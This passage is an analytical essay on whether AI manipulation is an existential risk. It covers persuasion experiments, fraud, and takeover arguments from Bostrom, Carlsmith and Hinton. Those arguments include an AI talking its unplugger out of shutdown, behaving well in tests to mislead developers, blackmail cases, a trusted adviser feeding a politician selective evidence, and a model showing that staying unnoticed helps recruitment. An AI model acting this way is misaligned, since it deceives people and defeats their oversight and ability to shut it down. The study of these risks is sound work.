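Evidence from real elections mostly concerns how people use AI, not whether it changes their votes. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, during the midterm campaign. Velez and colleagues report that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so even 0.01% is many conversations. But most users rarely discuss politics with chatbots.

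Campaigns can start political conversations with voters themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with the public. These reports show that somebody is trying to influence voters, but they can't show how many votes changed, because a secret campaign has no control group. Nobody can work this out from an election result either, because the result also depends on the candidates, the economy and other news.

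In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu and Hinrichs, 2026), 403 Americans debated with a chatbot. Some believed it was American and others believed it was Chinese, but the label made no difference to how far they changed their minds. A foreign government might therefore not need to hide where its chatbot came from.

Researchers disagree about how much this influence matters. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that AI persuasion is already affecting elections, mainly because AI can produce huge amounts of plausible information. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford's Reuters Institute, calls the persuasive power of AI "the least of anyone's problems" compared with elected leaders who break the law with impunity, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. His argument is about priorities, so it could be right even if AI does move some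 votes. Velez's results partly support Simon's view, but Velez didn't test the kind of campaign Olejnik has in mind, which would send out its own messages instead of hiding them in an assistant's answers.

#### Fraud

Fraud can succeed even if its average effect is tiny. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that an employee in Hong Kong had sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated copies of colleagues. The scam needed to fool only one person. Similarly, if a fraudster's chatbot contacts a million people and one in 10,000 sends $1,000, the fraudster makes $100,000. An experiment that tested the same chatbot on a few hundred volunteers could easily find no effect.

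Of these experiments, the quiz most resembles fraud, because people lost money by believing false arguments. Akbulut's finance results are also relevant, since the AI persuaded people to risk a small real bonus. Together they are good evidence that AI can harm individuals through bad advice. They don't measure how many people would hand over their savings, which no experiment could ethically test.

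### From one conversation to a whole society

The effect of AI persuasion on a population depends on how many people it reaches, how far it moves them and how much of the change lasts. Suppose that 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation a month before an election, that it moves them ten points on average, and that a third of the effect remains on election day. The average shift across all voters is

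0.05 × 10 × ⅓ ≈ 0.17 points.

That might decide a very close election, but it is far from controlling what a society believes. It also assumes nobody is arguing for the other side. If both campaigns have equally good chatbots, much of their influence could cancel out. Voters can also talk to friends, read the news or close the chat.

Permanent control of beliefs would be an existential catastrophe on the potential reading, but it would require influence that reaches almost everyone and doesn't fade. In the experiments with the longest follow-up, about 14% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Velez found no clear growth in influence over eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and Claude's influence on quiz takers weakened with repetition.

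These findings don't rule out AI swaying a whole society. People may come to rely on assistants for much more of their information, and a government could block the competing sources that volunteers in these experiments were free to consult. The experiments measured single conversations or a couple of months of ordinary use, so they can't show what would happen to people who took most of their news and advice from one assistant for years.

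## How an AI system could use manipulation to take power

The models in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told them to. In a takeover by manipulation, an AI system would pursue an aim of its own and choose whom to influence. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. A misaligned AI system has a reason to gain power, because power would help it reach almost any goal.
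2. People control some of the things it would need.
3. Influencing those people is one way to get them.
4. A sufficiently capable system could influence people on the scale that a takeover requires.

If all four are true, an AI could take over with the help of manipulation. But it might not try, since, as Thorstad argues, a system with a reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to seek it.

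### Why an AI would need people

An AI could have a reason to control people without being hostile to them. Ma quotes Hinton as saying that a superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". It would also have a reason to keep itself running, since it can't finish a task once it's switched off. Ma mentions cases in which an AI tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened its task. Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, but these cases show AI systems trying to achieve a goal by influencing a person.

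The more work people have automated, the less an AI would need from them to take power. Carlsmith observes that an AI could take control of automated factories, laboratories and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers. In May 2023, Hinton suggested that AI might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). AI still depends on people for such work, but it will depend on them less as robots do more of it.

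Carlsmith lists four ways an AI could get people to work for it: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. Some of this would be manipulation, such as promising a dying man a cure the AI doesn't have, but paying a fair wage for honest work would not be. Carlsmith also describes broader kinds of social influence, such as lobbying, helping a political candidate, steering research towards technology the AI could use, or spreading mistrust so that institutions respond badly.

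### Bostrom, Carlsmith and Hinton on persuasion

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom included social manipulation among six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the other five as improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI might not need all six at the start. For example, one that was very good at AI research could use it to give itself social skills.

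Bostrom calls these abilities "superpowers" and says an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. To have a superpower in persuasion, an AI would have to be more persuasive than all the world's parties, newspapers, churches, advertisers and rival AI systems put together, not just able to out-argue every politician in a one-to-one debate.

Carlsmith sets a lower standard, counting persuasion and manipulation among the tasks that can bring an AI significant power if it outperforms the best humans at them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called their results "definitive", citing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI has therefore come close to Carlsmith's standard for persuasion, at least in text conversations with strangers, but it is still far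 below Bostrom's. Carlsmith warns that outperforming the best individuals doesn't mean outperforming the best organisations, especially if they have trustworthy AI systems of their own.

Carlsmith also thinks that manipulation could begin before an AI is released. If release would give a system more influence, it has a reason to convince its developers that it is safe. It might behave well in tests for that reason alone, or appeal to their sense that they ought to treat it fairly, whether or not it has a good case. He notes that adults can easily spot a child's lies but would find it much harder to spot those of someone far cleverer than themselves. Developers who had learned to catch crude attempts at manipulation might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

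A common objection is that people could always unplug a dangerous AI. When the comedian Jon Stewart raised this in a conversation transcribed in *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton replied that an AI much smarter than people would talk to "the guy who's in charge of unplugging it" and persuade him that unplugging it would be a very bad idea. Hinton had made much the same prediction on American television two years earlier, as Hogg (2023) reports in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*.

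Hinton added that someone who wanted to invade the US capital wouldn't have to go there, but would "just have to be good at persuasion". He was presumably thinking of January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. That example also shows a limit of persuasion, because Congress went back to work the same night and confirmed the election result. Similarly, talking one engineer out of shutting down an AI would protect it only if nobody else could shut it down.

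### The case for greatly superhuman persuasion

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence. Hinton went further at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, warning that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy, according to Egan's report for CNN.

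One reason to expect this is that AI systems can learn from far more conversations than any person can. A salesman learns mainly from his own customers, but Hinton pointed out in 2023 that what one copy of a model learns can be shared with all the others. Another reason is that people may form lasting relationships with AI systems that seem human, which *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicts will make those systems more persuasive.

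*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people should imagine a persuasive AI as a trusted adviser, but mistakenly imagine a salesman. Its main example is a busy politician whose AI has given him excellent advice for a long time. He once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells him that his longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. Over the next month, his chief of staff remarks that the adviser has been absent a lot, a think tank publishes a critical report, and constituents send angry emails. Much of this comes from the AI or from people who rely on it. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows him only the weakest arguments.

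The politician's trust is reasonable, since believing the AI has usually served him well. Checking everything it tells him would take time, and a rival who trusted his own AI would move faster. The AI also doesn't need to convince him of anything absurd. According to the essay, an AI probably couldn't persuade people that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably would never need to.

Persuasion experiments have not tested this kind of influence, because no participant had relied on the AI for years to make important decisions. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues came closest and found little effect, but its assistant mostly inserted arguments about basic income into chats about other things. The politician's story is plausible as an account of how an AI could create a single false belief about a colleague. It is less convincing as a general account of how AI would behave, because it assumes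 that training has failed to make the AI honest and that other AI systems don't expose the lie.

### The case for limits

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes him and mostly agrees, though it allows that an AI with more than ten words could do more. It argues that intelligence can't always make up for having few ways to act. A computer that plays chess far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and an AI that can only talk is in a similar position.

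The essay sets out a ladder of persuasive ability and gives reasons for doubting each step.

| Level | What the AI could get people to do | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Accept a well-supported idea that it explains | None, since AI already does this |
| Ordinary human | Buy a car, as they might from a good salesman | People often persuade by offering something in return, such as money or status |
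| Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to a new cause | Such leaders may owe more to circumstances than to skill |
| Many leaders at once | Join the same cause in large numbers, each for reasons that suit them | Tailoring may add little beyond about 100 types of person |
| Hypnotic | Do some things they would never normally do | Hypnosis seems to work only on willing people, if it works at all |
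| Complete control | Do anything their bodies can do | Brains may be too complicated to predict, and conversation reveals too little about them |

*Levels of superpersuasion* says that anything beyond "many leaders at once" would be very surprising. Its point about offering something in return also weakens Hinton's comparison with a three-year-old, because the adult in that comparison has candy to offer. But an AI without money can still offer good advice, which was all the politician's AI needed to offer.

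Persuasion may also be harder to improve than other abilities. In the comments on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, one reader suggests that evolution made people very good at persuading each other, because persuasion helped them to have children, but did little for their mathematical ability. AI might therefore surpass people at mathematics long before it does at persuasion, though the reader admits that the persuasiveness of current models is evidence against this. Bocconi University describes a study that found signs of a ceiling on persuasion. Small models could already match humans at persuading people with a single message, so larger ones had little room to improve. But nobody had trained those models specifically to persuade, and a ceiling for one message might not apply to months of conversation.

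Even a very persuasive AI would face opposition. *Slightly super persuasion will do* recounts a friend's view that there is something like an efficient market for power. If a clever speaker could easily take over a country, someone would already have done it, and others would have learned to prevent it. People also react when something strange happens, whereas a flawed computer program stays flawed until someone repairs it. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI trader owning a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that before that happened, the world would close the stock markets and require buyers to sign for shares in person, on paper.

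Other AI systems could also argue against a manipulative one. Carlsmith expects that by the time such systems exist, people will have better defences, including AI systems that help detect bad behaviour. Misaligned systems with different aims might also obstruct each other. But a second AI could expose a lie only if it was in a position to notice it and had a reason to report it. The listener would then have to decide which AI to believe, and might dismiss the disagreement as a mistake.

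Small shifts in average opinion are also very different from control. Even if an AI decided an election, the winner would still be a human with her own aims, who would face courts, opponents and another election. More intelligence also doesn't always bring more power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asks whether a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but no great power over it.

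### Influencing a few well-placed people

These limits matter much more for an AI that has to win over a whole population than for one that needs only a few people who already hold power. A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose an AI needs the help of *n* people and approaches candidates one at a time. Each time, it has a probability *s* of winning the person over and a probability *r* that the person realises what is happening and raises the alarm, which ends the attempt. Otherwise it moves on to someone else. Its chance of success is

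(*s* / (*s* + *r*))ⁿ.

If *s* is 20% and *r* is 5%, the AI has about a 33% chance of recruiting five people but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of recruiting 50. These chances depend only on the ratio of *s* to *r*, so being hard to notice helps the AI as much as being persuasive. The story of the politician is therefore more worrying than a brilliant sales pitch, because he sees nothing to report. The model is crude. It ignores the possibilities that people who have agreed might vouch for the AI, that rumours might put others on their guard, and that there may be only a few people in the right jobs.

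*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI could help several ambitious people, then concentrate on those who made progress. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait. It could also start with the head of an AI company, since the company's products write software for much of the world and talk to hundreds of millions of people.

History gives this argument some support, because individuals have taken over countries without being superhuman. But the ambitious people who succeeded are better remembered than the many who failed, so history can't show that anyone could do so reliably. Grigori Rasputin gained great influence over Russia's last tsar and tsarina, partly because they believed he could heal their sick son. He needed to convince only two people, but others noticed his influence, and some of them murdered him.

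A human ally would also have his own aims. A dictator who owed his position to an AI might still decide to switch it off, so the AI would have to keep influencing him or find a way to do without him. One commenter on the same essay asked what an AI would do with its new power if it couldn't run a civilisation without people. Another answered that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved the alignment problem, get people to build robots faster, and take over once it no longer needed human help.

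An AI might only have to keep people's trust until it controlled enough machines to hold power without it. This seems more plausible than holding power permanently by talking alone, because the persuasive effects that researchers have measured usually fade.

### Whether an AI would need manipulation at all

An AI capable of taking over the world might not use persuasion if it could get what it needed by hacking, making money or using force. *Slightly super persuasion will do* raises this objection to its own scenario, saying that a superintelligence would probably have much faster ways to gain power. Whether the objection is serious depends on what role manipulation is supposed to play.

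Manipulation is very unlikely to be necessary for an AI to take over. A society with enough automated weapons and factories could lose control of them to an AI that had never deceived anyone. People might also hand over power willingly. Carlsmith imagines scientists who create chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans and find that the chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and make fortunes. Even people who knew the risks would feel strong pressure to use the chimpanzees and give them influence, because their competitors would, so the chimpanzees could gain a great deal of power without lying.

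An AI could take over by manipulation alone only if it had something close to the social manipulation superpower Bostrom describes, or if it could manipulate a few people with the power to give it lasting control and nobody else could stop them. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but it gives little reason to expect it.

Manipulation is much more likely to contribute to a takeover alongside other methods than to achieve one alone. Every method has limits. Hacking depends on how good the defences are at the time, developing new technology takes laboratories and experiments, and making money depends partly on where the AI starts. A system that was weak in one area could make up for it by manipulating people. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face combined hacking with deception, and there is no reason to think a more ambitious system would limit itself to one of them.

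### Consequences for the distinctness and independence claims

If an AI could realistically take over through manipulation alone, that would refute the claim that the two categories are distinct. If manipulation only contributed to a takeover, whether the claim fails would depend on how much manipulation contributed. A takeover that would have failed if one official had not believed a lie clearly belongs in both categories. A takeover in which an AI seized an army of robots and told a guard an incidental lie involves manipulation only trivially.

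The independence claim is harder to test in this way because it holds AI's capability fixed. Persuasiveness is part of that capability, so the claim isn't refuted just because persuasion would help with a takeover. The manipulation itself has to change the probability of a takeover, as it would if influencing many people let an AI gain power it could not otherwise have gained. But an AI might also take over by manipulating only five officials, in a world where manipulation was not widespread.

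Widespread manipulation could even make a takeover less likely. Carlsmith calls early, correctable attempts by AI systems to gain power "warning shots", and thinks they should alarm people. If people caught their AI assistants lying, they might refuse to put them in charge of anything important. This effect would also refute the independence claim.

If the argument fails, the effect on the two claims depends on which premise is wrong. If AI systems have no reason to seek power, takeover becomes much less likely, with or without manipulation. If machines can supply everything an AI needs, takeover remains a danger but may not involve manipulation, and this objection to distinctness no longer applies. If AI never becomes persuasive enough to take over through persuasion alone, it could still combine persuasion with other methods, so only the strongest version of the argument fails. The two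 claims would still be open to challenge in all of these cases, because a person could use AI to manipulate others with permanent results.

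## How human use of AI manipulation could cause irreversible harm

People could cause irreversible harm with AI manipulation even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. A ruler might use manipulation to gain control of a country and then make that control permanent. Alternatively, advertisers, political parties and foreign governments might each use it for their own ends until a society could no longer agree on facts or correct its mistakes. In both cases, it is hardest to show that people could never undo the damage.

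### A ruler who makes power permanent

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. The troops they relied on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* warns that advanced AI could remove this need, because a ruler could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to him alone. A head of state might press the army to buy systems that put his orders above the law. The army might then rush to use them without adequate safeguards in order to compete with other countries.

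Manipulation could help him get that far. Like an AI seeking power for itself, he might gain more by influencing a few ministers or generals than by spreading propaganda among voters. But ministers and generals have the most reason to protect themselves, and a government that discovered such an attack would probably outlaw the method quickly. Mass propaganda is harder to ban because it looks much like ordinary campaigning.

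Once in power, the ruler may be able to prevent protests without changing anyone's opinion of him. Suppose that 800 of a town's 1,000 adults oppose the government, and that each of them will join a protest if they expect at least 500 others to come. They will all protest if they know how many opponents there are, but they will all stay at home if the government's AI assistants convince each of them that only 50 neighbours agree. Their opinion of the government will not have changed, so a researcher who measured only that would find that the manipulation had no effect. This works only if people believe the assistants, and citizens of dictatorships often learn to distrust official sources.

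None of these methods is new. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI does not create authoritarian practices but makes them cheaper, extends their reach and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Cost matters because a secret police force that needs an officer to listen to every telephone call can monitor only a few calls.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could also make a regime last. Surveillance and accurate lie detection could identify dissenters. Human supporters may lose faith in a regime, but a ruler might be able to give AI supporters values that never change. AI might also let governments make promises they cannot break, such as to retaliate against any attack even if doing so would greatly harm them. A world government that used such methods would have no rival states to defeat it.

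An AI would stay loyal permanently only if the ruler could choose its values and check that they stay the same, which developers cannot yet do reliably. If he got this wrong, the AI might not be loyal, which could replace the danger of a permanent dictatorship with the danger of an AI takeover.

If he got it right, he would need manipulation less, because a ruler with a reliable robot army can survive even if everybody knows he is lying. Manipulation therefore matters most while he still depends on people, either on his way to power or because he has chosen to rule by controlling what they believe.

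### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

A society could also lose the ability to correct its mistakes without anyone planning it. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a shock it might otherwise have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control.

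A superintelligence could reach every important system from a single source, whereas in the accumulative case many separate AI systems each damage a few areas. The damage then spreads through the connections between those areas. For example, investors who couldn't tell real news from fake might sell their shares in a panic, and people who lost their jobs as a result might become more receptive to propaganda.

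Ord uses the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad in total, and says that an existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh presents her view as an alternative to this conventional one, but the two views differ less than this suggests. Her hypothesis includes a triggering event, and even a slow decline must pass a last point at which people could still have reversed it, even if nobody notices at the time. Ord's own list of catastrophes also includes an unrecoverable dystopia, which could develop over decades.

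The two views suggest different precautions. Someone who expects a decisive event will watch the most powerful AI systems, as inspectors watch nuclear material. Kasirzadeh agrees that this is necessary, but also wants separate bodies to monitor areas such as finance and the news and share what they find, because problems that look manageable individually may be dangerous together.

### The "perfect storm MISTER"

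Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment called MISTER, set in 2040. The name comes from the harms in the table, which build up before the crisis begins.

| Harm | The world by 2040 |
|---|---|
| **M**anipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. People who have fallen for one attempt to influence them are easier to influence again. |
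| **I**nsecurity | Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hacked devices attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Fake messages convincingly imitate people's friends. |
| **S**urveillance and erosion of **T**rust | Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who change their behaviour because somebody might be watching. |
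| **E**conomic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. |
| **R**ights infringement | AI systems routinely invade people's privacy and single some of them out for unjustified scrutiny. |

The crisis then unfolds as follows:

1. Attackers use AI to hit power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
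2. Financial markets, which were already unstable, collapse. People protest and riot.
3. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, so governments struggle to restore order.
4. Errors in AI systems that used to cause little trouble now disrupt hospitals and communications.
5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

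Propaganda does most of its damage after something else has caused the blackout, when officials need people to believe them. Suppose a city warns that its tap water is unsafe until the power returns. If half the residents think the warning is fake, many of them will fall ill, and hospitals without electricity will have to treat them.

In a simplified version of the scenario,

P(permanent collapse) = P(shock) × P(no recovery | shock).

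Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a shock such as an attack on the power grids, and a 1% chance that a healthy society would never recover from it. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.1%. If widespread manipulation raised that 1% to 3%, the overall risk would triple to 0.3%, even though manipulation had no part in causing the shock.

These numbers are only an illustration. The story shows how manipulation could contribute to a collapse, but Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities. She acknowledges that researchers still need to model how the harms reinforce each other and test those models against historical data.

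### Manipulation as a risk factor

An existential risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. Researchers can ask how much such a factor adds to existential risk, much as epidemiologists estimate how many deaths smoking causes through cancer and heart disease. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the example of a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's future but could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones. The paper's definition also covers anything that makes people less able to respond to an existential risk.

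By this measure, AI manipulation's contribution to existential risk is how much the risk would fall if the manipulation stopped and AI's other abilities stayed the same. If that amount is not zero, the independence claim is false.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already makes it harder for people to reach decisions together. Social media companies use algorithms that promote whatever keeps people's attention, often by making them angry. Voters become more polarised, their representatives refuse to compromise, and parliaments struggle to pass laws about serious dangers. Convincing fakes also create what researchers call the "liar's dividend", because a politician filmed taking a bribe can say the video is a deepfake.

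AI manipulation can do more harm when the response to a danger depends more on ordinary people. In a pandemic, millions of people have to decide whether to isolate themselves or take a vaccine, and false stories about COVID-19 spread widely on social media. Limiting climate change also depends partly on what the public does and which policies it accepts. By contrast, a space agency could try to deflect an asteroid whether or not most people believed it was coming, although polarised politicians might refuse to pay for the spacecraft.

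Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen aim to identify these pathways, not measure them, and they mostly leave aside AI's potential benefits, which might be considerable. Ord observes that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, but that it counts for more in a culture of rigorous debate. AI that checked claims accurately could strengthen such a culture, so AI's overall effect on public debate could be good even if manipulation harms it.

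There is a stronger case that manipulation is a risk factor than that AI in general is one, because manipulation by definition undermines people's reasoning. Small deceptions might also serve as warnings, but more manipulation would make a society safer overall only if people learned a great deal from them.

### Persuasion tools and gradual disempowerment

Political movements could use AI to persuade their own members as well as their opponents. A party might offer its supporters an assistant that answers their doubts, recommends articles they will like and prepares them for arguments with relatives. Supporters might use it gladly, believing it helped them see the truth. Large movements would have more money and data to build such tools, so a few powerful ideologies might drive out the rest. Or there might be as many ideologies as today, each with followers who hardly ever changed their minds.

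Neither outcome requires an AI that can convince anyone of anything. If a party usually loses 5% of its members each year and its AI assistant cuts this to 4%, about 66% of today's members will still belong after ten years instead of 60%. That difference could make compromise harder just when people needed to agree on how to handle advanced AI, though it would not drive a society mad.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, begins with a different worry, that societies might stop needing people. Economies and governments serve people partly because customers and voters demand it, and partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could replace these people one job at a time, and companies or countries that held back would lose out to competitors. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as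 some oil-rich states can ignore people whose taxes they don't need.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. An ideology that ruined the lives of all its followers would tend to die out, because it needs living people to pass it on. If AI systems could write, improve and spread it without human help, the ideology could keep spreading however much harm it did.

Both accounts depend on harmful ideas changing faster than people learn to resist them, but they differ in why anyone would persuade people. A movement that uses persuasion tools wants votes, donations and work from its members. In gradual disempowerment, people have less to offer as machines replace them, and a company that needs no workers has no reason to manipulate them into working harder. Manipulation is therefore not essential to gradual disempowerment, but it could keep people from stopping the process while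 they still can. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same to avoid regulation.

A government could protect its citizens from AI manipulation by deciding which AI-generated material they may see, but a later government could use the same power to control what they believe. A law meant to prevent the slow decline of public debate might therefore make a permanent dictatorship easier to establish.

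### Whether people could undo the damage

There is little historical evidence that propaganda can keep a regime in power forever. Nazi Germany controlled newspapers, radio and schools, but lasted only 12 years before foreign armies defeated it. East Germany's secret police had informers throughout the country but could not save the government in 1989. North Korea is the most worrying exception. One family has ruled it since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice.

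Even a regime that lasts for generations may be far from permanent. If it has the same probability *h* of falling each year, its chance of surviving for *n* years is

(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about an even chance of lasting 34 years, but only about a one in 600 million chance of lasting 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need to reduce its yearly chance of falling to about 0.07%.

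AI would therefore have to protect a regime against nearly everything that brings governments down. Suppose half of the 2% annual risk comes from revolts and disloyal officials, and AI eliminates both. The regime would still have a 50% chance of falling within 69 years because of wars, famines and succession struggles. A world government might last longer, because it would have no foreign enemies and might become more secure as its technology improved.

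Lock-in is the usual name for a state of society that nobody within it can reverse. *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, identifies lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own case that this century could affect life for billions of years, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

It is even harder to show that a decline in public debate would be permanent, because no ruler would be working to maintain it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a collapse in one region could quickly spread worldwide, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a disaster to spread, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody would recover, since the same connections helped scientists share their findings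 and countries obtain vaccines.

Societies have also adapted to new media before, though they sometimes suffered terribly in the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. That war ended nearly two centuries after Gutenberg built his press. Kulveit and colleagues compare protective habits, such as ignoring spam, to antibodies that people develop against new dangers. They fear AI will produce new forms of manipulation faster than people can develop these habits.

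Jedlička thinks both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group underestimate resistance. They describe how each harm makes the others worse but say much less about how people might fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and striking Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI in 2023. People who feel that something threatens their freedom often try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union, for example, might cushion job losses better than the United States.

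These are good reasons to doubt that the whole world would slide smoothly into disempowerment, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The loom-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it grew. Differences between countries help only as long as at least one free country can defend itself. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. People can look back only on the crises that humanity survived, so even a perfect record of recovery would not guarantee that humanity would recover from the next crisis.

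Researchers could look for signs of irreversibility long before anything became permanent. If AI makes dictatorships more durable, defections and successful protests should fall more in dictatorships that adopt it than in similar ones that don't. Using AI to replace soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order would be a clearer warning than any amount of propaganda. For public debate, researchers could track how long false beliefs last after someone corrects them, and whether people who have relied on one AI assistant for years still change their minds when they hear from other sources.

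Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of popular content created by AI rather than people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become. These measures would be useful for tracking dependence on AI, but they would measure manipulation poorly, because an accurate encyclopedia written by AI would raise AI's share of content without misleading anyone.

### When manipulation is itself an existential risk

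Manipulation is part of an existential risk when it directly helps cause the catastrophe, and a risk factor when it makes another danger more likely or harder to survive.

| Route | Role of manipulation |
|---|---|
| A ruler permanently controls what nearly everyone believes | Existential risk itself |
| A ruler gains power by manipulation, then keeps it permanently with loyal machines | Existential risk itself, if he would have failed without manipulation |
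| Manipulation permanently destroys humanity's ability to recognise and correct serious mistakes | Existential risk itself |
| Distrust makes a pandemic, a war or a blackout harder to survive | Risk factor |
| Machines replace people while companies manipulate voters into accepting it | Usually a risk factor |

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a similar distinction. They treat damage to public debate mainly as a risk factor, but say that a stable, repressive regime like the one in George Orwell's *1984* would be an existential catastrophe in its own right. They also cite scholars who think a world in which truth had lost its meaning would be one too.

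The risk-factor routes are the easiest to believe, because manipulation only has to make some other catastrophe slightly more likely. The routes that begin with a ruler are more speculative, because although dictators have often used propaganda to gain power, none has made a dictatorship permanent. The least convincing route is that public debate decays forever with no ruler and no outside shock, since every later generation would have to fail to repair it.

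If any of the first three routes in the table is possible, it is a counterexample to the distinctness claim. The last two count only against the independence claim. Even a tiny effect on the probability of a catastrophe would refute the independence claim, but it would be a weak reason to spend money on preventing manipulation instead of, say, monitoring for new viruses.

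## How the division affects safety priorities

A funder choosing between work on existential risk and work on manipulation needs to know how much harm an extra million dollars would prevent on each. That depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, how much the money would reduce that likelihood, and how much others already spend on it. So two funders who agree about the size of both dangers can still disagree about which one to fund.

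### The case for putting existential risk first

People who put existential risk first often appeal to the enormous number of future lives at stake, but their argument works even for someone who counts only people alive today. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million deaths in expectation. A programme that reduced that chance from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

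An existential catastrophe would be irreversible, which is a reason to start work on safeguards early. Legislators can rewrite a law against AI fraud if it fails, but safeguards against an existential catastrophe have to work the first time.

Existential risk may also be neglected. A bank that stops fraud saves money for itself and its customers, but a company that prevents an AI takeover receives only a tiny share of the benefit, so it has less reason to pay for the work. Yet *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, describes misaligned superintelligence as a popular research subject in technical circles. He suspects that researchers like it because it seems like the one AI risk they could solve just by thinking hard. He leaves out present harms because other people already study them, but he includes much more powerful manipulation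 among the future dangers that mostly get less research. Neglect can therefore be an argument for working on manipulation too.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the argument from stakes to Pascal's wager, the idea that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction would outrank every other problem however unlikely it was. They point out that people don't set priorities this way. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on preventing a strike because one is so unlikely.

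The calculation about 800,000 lives doesn't use infinity, and 1% is not a tiny probability. Homeowners routinely insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The more serious difficulty is that the funder's answer depends almost entirely on a guess that the programme reduced the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody can check. If the effect were a hundred times smaller, the programme would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If the programme made dangerous systems look safe enough to release, it might lead to more deaths.

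Richards and his co-authors also think people have time to wait. AI still depends on people for its power and hardware, and each major step in the long process of automating that work would be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger growing and intervene. This is a good reason to watch for those steps, but a checkpoint helps only if people are willing to stop there, and competition between companies and countries would push them to continue. Waiting is also riskier if the safeguards take many years to develop. Richards and his co-authors don't want research on existential risk to end, but they deny that it should rank as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

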